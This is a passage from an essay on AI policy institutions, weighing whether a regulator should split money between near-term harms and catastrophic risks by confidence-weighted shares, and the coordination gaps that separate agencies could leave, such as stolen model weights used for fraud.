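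But nobody can check whether 20 percent is the right level of confidence in a moral view. If a committee lists three versions of one view and gives every item an equal share, that view gets three times as much money as a view listed once. If the shares change when members leave but not when new evidence arrives, they probably reflect who is on the committee. Dividing money this way also doesn't take results into account, so the $40 million may go to a program that achieves almost nothing while a much better one goes unfunded.

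Shares work particularly badly for decisions that can't be split. The regulator can't release half of a model's weights, and one team might pay to spread open models while another tries to restrict them. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say compromise is unlikely to work for AI policy in general for this reason, although they consider it healthy in research funding. The regulator could likewise use shares to fund research and decide questions about release separately.

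If separate bodies handle the two kinds of harm, staff working on one can't be reassigned whenever the other is in the news. One agency could deal with fraud and benefit decisions and another with catastrophes, and the public could judge each by its own aims. The legislature would still have to set both budgets, so the dispute over how to divide the money would move there.

The greater danger is a problem that belongs to both agencies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that when safety and ethics researchers keep to separate agendas, both fields can neglect issues that concern them, and each may reinvent the other's methods. Their evidence is about research, but agencies could fail in much the same way. Suppose criminals steal a model's weights and use them for thousands of small frauds. The fraud agency may leave the theft to the catastrophe agency, which may ignore it because nobody has died.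 Signs of this failure would include cases that the agencies keep passing back and forth, incidents that neither records, and two expensive laboratories testing the same model. A shared incident register and a deadline for deciding who takes each case would catch some of these failures, but only if someone has the authority to assign a case that neither agency wants.
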